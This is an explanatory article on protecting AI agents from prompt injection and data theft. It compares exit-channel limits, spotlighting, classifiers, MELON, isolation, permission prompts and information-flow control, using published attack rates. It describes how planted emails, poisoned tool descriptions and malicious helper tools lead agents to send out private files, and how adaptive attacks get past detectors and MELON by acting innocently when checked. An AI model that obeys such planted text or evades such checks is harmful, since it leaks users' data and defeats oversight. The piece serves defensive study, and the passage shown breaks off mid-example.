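OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing requests much more strictly. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's controlled network. The attacker's server would then receive nothing when ChatGPT opened a page, and this channel would leak no data whether the attacker had 36 pages or 10,000.

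The setting also disables Deep Research and agent mode, and ChatGPT may not show images in its answers. Search results can be out of date or missing. OpenAI recommends the setting only for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection.

Lockdown Mode can leave other channels open. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. If they allow an app that can post where an attacker can read, the agent can still leak data through it. Lockdown Mode also does not keep planted instructions out of the context, so they can still make an answer wrong.

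On personal accounts and smaller business plans, Lockdown Mode blocks write actions and live access to outside services when they conflict with its protections. These users can turn it off for a single chat. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so Codex needs its own restrictions.

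## Defences that train, instruct or screen the model

Restrictions on exit channels take effect after an attacker has redirected the agent. Developers also try to prevent this by training the model to distrust some of what it reads or by screening its input and planned tool calls. Nearly all of these defences depend on a trained model recognising an attack, so an attacker who can keep trying may still get through.

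### What each defence reads and changes

| Defence | What it reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions by source | Example conversations, before release | The model's weights |
| Marking untrusted text | Tool results | Adds markers around them and an instruction not to obey what is inside |
| Repeating the user's request | The request | Adds a second copy after the tool result |
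| Classifier | Tool results or tool descriptions | Removes suspicious text before the agent reads it |
| Check on planned calls | The call the agent is about to make | Blocks the call or trims its arguments |

To train a model to rank instructions, its developers show it conversations in which text from different sources conflicts, and reward it for following the source with more authority. StruQ, a research system, does this by separating the instruction from the data with special markers and putting attacks in the data during training.

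Marking untrusted text is often called *spotlighting*, and repeating the user's request is called *prompt sandwiching*. Both add text to the context and rely on the model to follow the right instructions. A classifier runs outside the agent and screens text for planted instructions before the agent reads it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with a screening product called Prompt Shields.

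MELON checks an agent's planned tool calls by running the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results from the first run. If the agent makes the same call again, the tool results probably prompted it, so MELON raises an alarm.

### Five defences on models from 2024

Evertz and colleagues added five defences to their tool-trained agents. Two of them marked untrusted text, one with random characters and the other with XML tags. The other three screened it. One asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the text was malicious, one used Meta's classifier PromptGuard, and one measured *perplexity*, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model (here GPT-2) gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ after reading the tokens before it, a text of t tokens has perplexity

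PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity filter with a threshold of 200 would pass a text in which every token has a probability of 1/20 (a perplexity of 20) and block one in which every token has a probability of 1/1,000 (a perplexity of 1,000). Such a filter can catch an encoded or misspelled instruction, but it can miss a fluent, polite request, which looks like ordinary mail.

The defences cut the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B remained the most vulnerable, with 24.35% of attacks succeeding.

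These rates are averages over five defences, so they do not show which one worked best. One perfect defence and four useless ones would have cut the average by a factor of only 1.25, so at least two must have helped. The agents and screening models are now old, and the results are useful mainly as a baseline.

### Screening poisoned tool descriptions

A poisoned tool description is harder to screen than a planted email because legitimate descriptions also contain instructions. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu and colleagues studied descriptions that direct the agent to report the conversation to the attacker's tool. They tested three defences on GPT-4o with the GitHub server.

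| Defence | Attack success | Field accuracy | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 94.8% | None |
| Prompt sandwiching | 59.6% | 84.7% | −4.3 points |
| GPT-4o reviews each description | 55.4% | 85.5% | −5.6 points |
| IPIGuard, which checks how calls depend on each other | 60.5% | 90.9% | −2.3 points |

Prompt sandwiching reminds the agent of the user's task, but the reminder doesn't conflict with this attack, which lets the agent finish that task and only adds a call. IPIGuard probably fails because the description is already in the context when the agent plans its calls, so the extra call can look like a normal part of the plan.

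The GPT-4o reviewer rejected only 11% of the poisoned descriptions. Hu and colleagues report that attacks using the descriptions it allowed succeeded 55.4% of the time. Counting the rejected descriptions as failed attacks gives an overall success rate of about 49% (0.89 × 55.4%).

They also tested two detectors on the descriptions alone. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text being checked, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of an attack. It missed all 100 poisoned descriptions, possibly because the instructions in them apply at the end of a task and do not stop a model from repeating a key first. The other detector examines the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it reads a text, looking for signs that the model is treating the text as an instruction. It caught 91 of the 100 poisoned descriptions but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones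 (85.53%).

Suppose someone runs the second detector on a catalogue of 1,000 tools, of which 10 are poisoned:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Harmless | 846.7 | 143.3 | 990 |
| Total | 855.8 | 144.2 | 1,000 |

Only 9.1 of the 855.8 alarms, about 1 in 94, would be genuine. If the catalogue removed every flagged tool, it would lose most of its honest tools and probably still contain a poisoned one. If people checked the alarms instead, they would have to read 856 descriptions, which is not much less work than reading all 1,000. For half of the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 9.1/990, or about 0.9%.

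Hu and colleagues tested these defences with only one model and one server, and another detector might separate the two groups better. They suggest authorising the extra call itself, because harmful calls are easier to tell from harmless ones than harmful wording is from harmless wording. For example, a host could require the user's approval before an agent sends one server's results to another.

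### Defences against helpful-looking tools

The malicious helpers that Chord generates, such as the one that offers to find a company's ticker, work without suspicious instructions. Chord's developers added four defences to their test agents and repeated the attacks on ten tools. The table shows how often the agent called the helper and how often the helper received the data it requested.

| Defence | Helper runs first: called / got data | Helper runs second: called / got data |
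|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% / 49.4% | 73.3% / 45.8% |
| Trimming of arguments | 65.6% / 54.9% | 74.3% / 43.8% |
| Removal of unneeded tools | 67.4% / 51.1% | 56.5% / 61.5% |
| Spotlighting | 60.5% / 59.0% | 79.0% / 40.2% |
| Injection detector | 76.9% / 50.0% | 75.9% / 61.5% |

No defence lowered the rate of data theft by more than 6 percentage points, and some of the rates rose. Each call rate comes from at most 50 rounds, so a difference of up to about 18 points could be due to chance. A modest benefit is still possible, but the tests rule out anything close to full protection.

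The injection detector and spotlighting look for instructions in a tool's output, but these helpers return only plausible data. The argument filter removes details unrelated to the user's request, but the attacker designs the helper so that the details it collects seem related.

Chord's developers reported that removing unneeded tools worked best. Before the agent starts, a model reads the request and keeps only the tools the task requires. However, this filter sometimes removed legitimate tools too, as when it dropped the search engine along with the malicious tool for a question about share prices. Chord's developers could also bypass the filter by adding a sentence to the malicious tool's description saying that the tool was necessary.

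### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence may do well in a test because the attacks were written before it existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let the attacker adapt to the defence. One of their methods scores candidate texts by running each against the defended system, has a language model rewrite the best ones, and repeats the cycle. They also used a gradient-based method, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

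They broke all 12 of the defences they tried, most of them with success rates above 90%. Two of the 12 mainly target jailbreaks, while the others cover each kind of defence in the first table:

- Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark.
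- Three detectors, including the PromptGuard classifier that Evertz and colleagues had used, failed more than 90% of the time. A fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.
- MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% against one who knew how it worked.

To beat MELON, the attacker added a condition to the text so that the agent behaved innocently whenever it was asked only for a summary. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of real mail.

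These percentages apply to a stronger attacker than a stranger who sends one email. The attacker could query the defended system many times and, in the automated attacks on detectors, could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The percentages therefore measure how often such an attacker eventually finds a text that works, not the chance that any single text works. They are not leak rates, because some of the attacks damaged integrity without exposing data.

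Nasr and colleagues leave open the possibility that training can help. In research on image classifiers, models became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks against them throughout training, rather than reusing a fixed collection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar attempt for language models. OpenAI trained an automated attacker through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing, and uses it to make its models more resistant to attacks.

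### Injection rates of current models

Suppliers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports they release with their models. Many of the rates come from benchmarks by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which compares several suppliers' models on a test of indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in outside content). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan test. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from the ART benchmark.

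| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Indirect injection | Not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART | 0.6% | 4.8% within 100 |
| Gemini models (Google) | ART | Not given | Up to 75.6% within 100 |
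| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |

Rates from different tests are not comparable, but in the first test the newest Claude model is clearly harder to redirect than its predecessor. The rate for OpenAI's models fell less, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-Red* states that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too well for the tests to measure further progress. A model that saturates those tests can evidently still fail one time in five when a stronger attacker gets 15 attempts.

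Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks comes from OpenAI's own test, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Sol is more or less robust than Opus 5.

The success rate of attacks can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the agent controlled a computer through its screen. It also reports that 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in coding. Opus 4.8 may not be more vulnerable than Opus 4.6 in that setting, since its test used an attacker that adapted to the model's responses.

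Safeguards outside the model reduce these rates further, by varying amounts:

| Model and setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in the Chrome browser | 8.0% | 7.6% with an older set, 1.4% with a newer one |
| Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The browser figures come from Anthropic, whose attacker combined many techniques already known to work. In that test, replacing the old safeguards with the new ones helped more than switching from the weaker Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Without safeguards, that switch lowered the rate from 13.8% to 8.0%.

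Opus 5 did better still as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, the result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The Decoder also notes OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

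These figures count successful attacks in general, so none of them is a rate of data theft. A model's leak rate could be lower than its injection rate if the model is especially unlikely to disclose private data, as Alizadeh and colleagues found for passwords, or higher in an agent whose tools make theft easy.

Most of the comparisons also come from Anthropic, whose own models do best in them, although an outside firm built the benchmark. Suppliers take part in some of the outside research too. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public injection contest, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and staff of British and American government institutes. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of indirect injection. Gray Swan pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, which should make the suppliers' claims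 easier to check.

### Repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for repeated planted messages works for any success rate p. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Evertz and colleagues measured a 24.35% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 70B with defences. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7565¹⁰ ≈ 94%. At the 0.2% rate reported for Opus 5, the chance is about 2% over ten attempts, 18% over a hundred and 86% over a thousand. If OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol is a rate per attempt, the chance over ten attempts is about 25%.

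The published results show that attempts are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's success rate of 4.7% per attempt would imply 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, independence would imply 3.0% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

A likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average for one attempt is 10%, which would imply 65% after ten attempts. But in the vulnerable half, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time, and in the other half none ever does, so the overall rate is about 45%. The formula always overestimates the average success rate over repeated attempts when the attacker's chance varies between targets and the attempts on each target are independent.

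It can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker can learn from each failure. Nasr and colleagues raised success rates from near zero to above 90% this way. If the victim uses a product anyone can buy, the attacker can open an account, test messages there and send the victim only the one that worked.

An attacker who doesn't care whose data they get can instead send one message to each of many people. At a success rate of 0.2%, messages to 10,000 users would redirect 20 agents on average, though the actual number could be far from 20 if every agent runs the same model and reads the same text. PYMNTS describes even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

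### Detection, cost and limited retries

A defence that fails against a persistent attacker with one target can still prevent many losses from an indiscriminate attacker. If an attacker sends one message to each of 1,000 people, and success rates match those for Opus 4.8 in the coding test, about 70 attacks succeed without safeguards and about 21 with them, a reduction of 70%. If the attacker instead makes 100 independent attempts against one person, the same safeguards lower the chance that at least one succeeds only from 99.9% to 88%.

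Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider detectors a useful but limited component because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Finding an adaptive attack can also take many queries. One well-known automated method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short piece of text. But Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day of rented computing can break it, and human attackers often need far fewer attempts.

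Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. Suppose that a monitor detects each failed attempt with probability d, and that the first detection ends the attack because the provider blocks the sender. An attacker who would otherwise continue indefinitely then succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If the monitor catches half of the unsuccessful attempts, an attacker whose attempts each have a 0.2% chance of success has about a 0.4% chance of succeeding before being caught. At 24.35% per attempt, that chance rises to 39%. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed in either case. Detection and a resistant model therefore help most together, because attacks must succeed rarely enough for the monitor to catch the attacker first.

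This benefit disappears if the provider cannot link the attempts. Blocking an email address does little to stop an attacker who can create another, and a monitor on the victim's account does not detect attempts that the attacker rehearses on their own account. If rehearsal raises the chance of success on the first real attempt to 50%, the attacker has a 67% chance of eventually succeeding against the same monitor.

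## Separating tools and limiting their permissions

A host can also limit what the model can reach, so that an attacker who misleads it gains less. These limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack, so an attacker cannot get past them just by rewording a message. But each limit either blocks a task the user might want or requires her to approve it.

### A separate model for each application

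*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, first called SecGPT, that gives each application its own instance of the language model and its own memory. Each application runs in a separate process and cannot see the others. A central program, the hub, receives the user's requests and carries every message between applications. A language model in the hub plans the task, but ordinary code moves the messages, so planted text cannot make it deliver one.

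Suppose the user asks for her signed lease to go to her landlord:

1. The hub chooses the mail application and notes that the file store may have to help.
2. The mail application's model asks the hub for a way to fetch a file, without learning which application provides it.
3. The user approves this, then approves the request itself, and the hub passes it to the file store's model in a fixed format.
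4. The file store's model finds the lease, and the user approves its return to the mail application.
5. The user approves the outgoing message.

That makes four approvals for one email. The user can let two applications exchange data for a session or permanently, but she cannot permanently approve irreversible actions such as sending mail.

Wu and colleagues tried the attack from the running example, using Gmail and Google Drive. A stranger's email contained instructions to take a document from the drive, mail it out and delete both messages. The attack worked on a comparison system without isolation. In IsolateGPT, the mail application's model followed the instructions but had no access to the drive. The attack ended when the user refused the model's request.

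Isolation can also prevent accidental disclosure. In another test, a user told a health application about her heart surgery and later booked a flight. The system without isolation passed her medical history to the booking application. IsolateGPT prompted her for permission before sharing it, and after she refused, she had to type in the details the booking needed.

### What depends on the user's refusal

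Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks, using GPT-4 and an extended version of *InjecAgent*. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, and every request included a warning that it might be malicious. The researchers assume that users who see the warning will refuse the request.

If a user approved every request, at most 7.6% of the attacks would succeed. Isolation therefore accounts for at least 12.6 of the 20.2 percentage points, and the user's judgement for the rest. Of the attacks that steal one application's data through another, about 34% succeeded without isolation, and about 15% led to a request for the user's approval in IsolateGPT.

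The security tests contained only attacks, so they do not show how often the hub warns about harmless requests. The hub may fail to warn about some harmful requests because it only compares each one with the plan it made. If a user asks to send her lease to her landlord, the hub expects the mail application to request a file. A planted email could change which file the application requests without triggering a warning, and the user would have to notice the wrong file name.

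The fixed message formats have a similar limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that software could check dates, whole numbers and web addresses without involving the user. These checks would keep out most planted instructions but not secrets, because a secret like the safe code 1492 would pass as a valid whole number.

The system does not cover attacks within one application, such as stealing password-reset emails from a mailbox. Only the approval step before sending would protect the user from them.

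IsolateGPT answered as many test requests correctly as the comparison system, but more slowly:

| Type of request | Without isolation | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No application | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One application | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several applications that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| 10 to 13 applications | 58.0 seconds | 126.7 seconds |

IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for about three quarters of the requests. This excludes the time a user would spend reading and answering permission prompts, because the researchers had the system approve them all automatically. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Newer models are faster and cheaper, but a request that uses several applications will still need more model calls than it would in one context.

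### Narrower credentials

A developer can keep a single model and limit what its credentials, the keys or tokens for each service, let it access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. A credential for the user's whole file store lets the agent open every contract in it, even if the task needs only one lease.

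| Restriction | What a misled agent can still leak | Task the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| File access to the lease folder only | Anything in that folder | Finding a document stored elsewhere |
| Read-only file access | Any file | Saving attachments or editing documents |
| Mail access without sending | Anything it can read, if it has another exit channel | Having the agent send the lease |
| No file access in sessions that read strangers' mail | Messages in the mailbox | Checking a stranger's letter against the lease |

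The read-only restriction in the second row does not protect confidentiality by itself, because stealing data requires only reading it. Read-only checks can also be badly written. The security company Akamai found that an MCP server for the database Apache Pinot accepted any query that began with "SELECT", the command for reading data. The server also did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it could query any table.

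Limiting an MCP server to certain folders protects the others only if something enforces the limit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends an MCP server a list of the folders the user has put in scope. But a malicious server running under the user's account could ignore that list and open other files, unless the operating system or a sandbox stopped it. A credential restricted by the file store doesn't have this weakness, because the store rejects requests for files outside the permitted folders.

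### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person who approves the agent's actions. Property C includes more than ways to send data out, so the rule also covers damage to integrity.

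The agent with mail and files has all three. Removing A limits it to reading mail from people the user trusts, so it can no longer summarise a stranger's message. A trusted sender might still forward hostile text or lose control of their account. Removing B takes away the user's files and existing mail, which the agent needs for nearly all its intended tasks. Removing C means that the agent sends only to trusted recipients or that the user checks each draft, so it can't answer new correspondents while she is away.

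Separate sessions let the user keep more of these tasks. One session could read strangers' mail without being able to send anything, and another could send documents without being able to read that mail. Each session needs a fresh context, and the host must not carry text between them. PromptArmor notes that an assistant's memories and projects can bring private data into later sessions. ZombieAgent, described earlier, used ChatGPT's memory to carry an attacker's instruction into later sessions.

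Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. It could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Planted text from the web would remain in the context, but the agent couldn't send the files out. Communication has to stay off after that, since restoring it would bring all three properties together.

Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of attacks deterministically. This claim is fair when code removes a property completely, but weaker when the system relies on a person's approval instead of removing C. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning, and acknowledges that approvals work poorly for background tasks.

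### What an approval covers

An approval prompt may name a tool, show the arguments of a call, or offer to remember the answer. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes several modes in Claude Code. In manual mode, the program asks before certain actions and may offer the option "Yes, and don't ask again". In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, so this mode has the same weaknesses as other trained detectors.

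Approving a tool permits much more than approving a single transfer. If a user permanently approves the send-mail tool while sending her lease to her landlord, the model can later use it to send a contract to a stranger without asking her. An approval for the transfer would cover only sending the lease from a specific file store to the landlord's address, and any other message would need a new prompt. But the prompt could not show a recipient that the tool's own code adds later, as postmark-mcp's did.

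Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that the security firm OX Security tested a remembered approval in Claude Code with the model Haiku 3.5. A malicious MCP server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, a settings file that often holds passwords, and received them without another approval prompt.

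OX Security says Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow", and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. Muncaster gives a result for only one model, which dates from 2024, so the test cannot show how often a current model would refuse the second request. It does show that the permission system would not stop a model that complied. An approval limited to the first file would have stopped the theft, but the user would have been asked to approve each new file.

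OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command-line coding agent, always requires approval for tools that their server marks as destructive, according to *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw* (2026). This helps prevent unwanted deletions if the server marks its tools correctly. It does little to prevent data theft, because a search that sends private data to an attacker isn't destructive, and a malicious server can leave the mark off.

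There is little direct evidence here about how often people approve harmful requests out of habit. Invariant Labs reported that many users choose "Always Allow", and Meta warns that users may confirm requests blindly, but neither published a measurement. In their tests, Wu and colleagues assumed users' refusals rather than observing them.

A high overall approval rate would not show whether people refuse harmful requests either. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything makes the right choice 99.9% of the time. Researchers would need to measure how many of the harmful requests people refuse, which they could do by placing simulated attacks among users' ordinary prompts.

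### Connectors that change after approval

An approval can also become outdated when the tool changes. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, which link the two assistants to outside services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. It found that 931 (37%) changed in some way.

Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, a Russian news report, put the finding in its headline as a third of connectors changing their permissions. The original study counts many other changes too:

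| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools with changed inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for writing | 21 |

A permission scope is one kind of access that a connector requests, such as reading files. Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, Brex's gained 16 and Dropbox's gained 8. If the total of 86 includes these 57 added scopes, the other 29 belong to at most 29 more connectors. At most 32 connectors, or about 1.3%, would then have added scopes.

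The other changes can still affect what leaks. Google Drive's connector gained tools, including some for sharing files, so a user who connected Drive only as a source of documents may have given the agent a new way to send data out. PromptArmor also points out that a tool that used to take an email address as input could start taking a name, home address and phone number.

Most of the added instructions help the agent use the connector, but they can cause extra disclosures. One connector, Aleph, includes an instruction to send feedback through a particular tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor notes that this feedback could contain sensitive data. The effect is similar to that of the logging call in *Log-To-Leak*, though the purpose of Aleph's instruction appears to be ordinary product improvement.

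PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors such changes, says they rarely prompted a notice or a new request for consent. It does not claim that the changes were malicious, and many only added features.

Codex CLI lets a developer list the tools that the model may see, which keeps out any tool a server adds later. But a changed description or a new input on a listed tool would still reach the model. Anthropic describes a broader control in Claude Code that lets an administrator fix the list of MCP servers employees can use, but it doesn't stop those servers from changing what they offer.

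A host could also store each approved tool definition and ask the user to approve it again if it changes. The study's 1,127 rewritten descriptions average about 0.45 per connector, so a user with ten typical connectors would see four or five such prompts in six weeks. A user could read that many, although some connectors change much more often than others.

The same hostname can later lead to a different server. Muncaster reports that OX Security checked 5,095 MCP server hostnames and found that over 2% no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and impersonate the original server.

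### What the protocol leaves to developers

The Model Context Protocol provides for consent, authorisation and changed tools, but much of the protection depends on the host or the server:

| | What the specification provides | What developers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A recommendation that hosts show a tool's inputs and let a person refuse the call | How often to ask and how much one approval covers |
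| Authorisation | The use of OAuth 2.1 between client and server | How the server stores credentials and what it may do in the service behind it |
| Changed descriptions | A way for the server to notify the host that its tools have changed | Whether to show the change and ask again |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing her password. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* describes a danger when an MCP server uses OAuth to connect users to another service, such as GitHub. If a user has already approved the server, GitHub may not ask her again, so an attacker's program that connects through the same server could take advantage of her earlier approval. Cloudflare therefore tells developers to have the server itself ask for the user's consent before sending her to GitHub.

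Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found that developers handled authentication, credentials and privileges in very different ways, without the shared baseline of security it had expected. It reported flaws in three servers. Two of the developers made fixes, but the third, Alibaba, declined to fix a server that reveals the structure of database tables to anyone who can reach it.

The dispute over responsibility became public in April 2026, when OX Security reported a flaw in STDIO, the method a host uses to start an MCP server as a program on its own machine. The host runs whatever start command its configuration contains. OX Security entered other commands in GPT Researcher, a research application, and the machine ran them even when no MCP server started. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the firm also ran commands on six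 live services. The download count in the title measures how widely developers use the software, not how many systems an attacker could take over.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic did not consider this a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and said developers were responsible for checking the commands. OX Security, which sells a product that finds such configurations, replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, cannot each be expected to find and fix the same flaw.

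Anthropic's argument applies well to a programmer who reads a proposed change on her own computer. A local server needs a command to start it, and the developer can judge which commands are legitimate better than a rule in the protocol could. The argument applies poorly to a public web application, because the person who enters and approves the command may be the attacker, while the data belongs to other customers who never see a prompt. A safe default in the shared software would protect many more people in that case than advice to each developer.

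The same distinction applies to the "always allow" test. The user approved access to a harmless file, and Anthropic's documentation may make clear that the approval covers more than that file. But she could not judge the request for her passwords when she answered the prompt, because the server had not yet made it.

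## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

*Information-flow control* limits where a file's contents can go after an agent opens it, which a permission to open the file does not do. It gives each piece of data a *label* that records where the data came from or who may read it, and checks the labels before the agent sends anything. The check runs in ordinary code, so an attacker who has misled the model still has to get past it. FIDES and CaMeL, two designs that apply this idea to agents, can both stop the attack on the mailbox and file store, but they also block some tasks users want done.

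### Denning's rule for combined data

The method dates from the 1970s. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access controls restricted who could open an object but not where its contents went afterwards. In her model, every object has a security class, and a flow relation defines which classes may flow into which others. When a program computes a value from two objects, the value takes a class at least as strict as both. For example, a note based on a medical record and a financial record may go only to a place cleared for both kinds of data.

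For an agent, a convenient label is the set of people who may read the data. If P(x) and P(y) are the permitted readers of x and y, anything derived from both has the readers

P(x, y) = P(x) ∩ P(y),

and the agent may send data d to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ P(d).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how this prevents a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not supposed to see the figures yet, has sent Alex a separate message. Once the agent has read both messages, only people allowed to read both can read what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore cannot reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply.

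Agents also need an *integrity* label that marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data counts as untrusted, and a policy can block important calls that depend on it.

### The mail-and-files attack, call by call

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her new mail, and a stranger's message contains instructions to send him a contract that only she and her lawyer may read.

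| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes her request | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone | No call to check |
| The agent reads the mail | Untrusted, {user, stranger} | Untrusted, {user, stranger} | Allowed |
| The agent opens the contract | Trusted, {user, lawyer} | Untrusted, {user} | Allowed |
| The agent mails the contract to the stranger | None | Unchanged | Blocked, because {stranger} ⊄ {user} |

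The model follows the planted instructions through to the last call, but the reader rule blocks that call, so the contract is not sent. An integrity rule that forbids sending mail from an untrusted context would block the same call. The two rules cover different harms, because a stranger's message could still get a file deleted under the reader rule, while the integrity rule would allow the accidental reply to Marco.

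### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, the code shows which variables feed into a result. But a language model can draw on any part of its context, so a conservative tracker has to give every output the combined label of everything the model has read. In Microsoft's example, this also blocks a reply to Priya, since {Priya} ⊄ {Alex}, so the agent has to ask Alex before sending her even a thank-you for the figures.

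The set of permitted readers can only shrink as the agent reads more, an effect sometimes called *label creep*. If a colleague may read each document with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that the agent can still write to that colleague is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% after five documents and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% after ten. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case of label creep label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

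One response is to estimate which inputs an output really used and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions described earlier. Its method removed significantly more label creep than six of the seven alternatives, and no attack call got past a policy on integrity. However, it kept the labels of almost all, but not all, attack-related pairs of inputs and calls. It ranked a random executed attack call as more suspicious than a random harmless one 93.2% of the time on an agent built on the model Granite, and 83.5% of the time on one built on Gemma. Such estimates reduce needless blocking but reintroduce the uncertainty that labels were meant to remove.

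### FIDES hides data behind variables

The other response is to keep restricted data out of the main model's context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that does this. Whenever a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context already has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents just before the call.

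Some tasks need the contents. Suppose the user asks the agent to check her last three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one:

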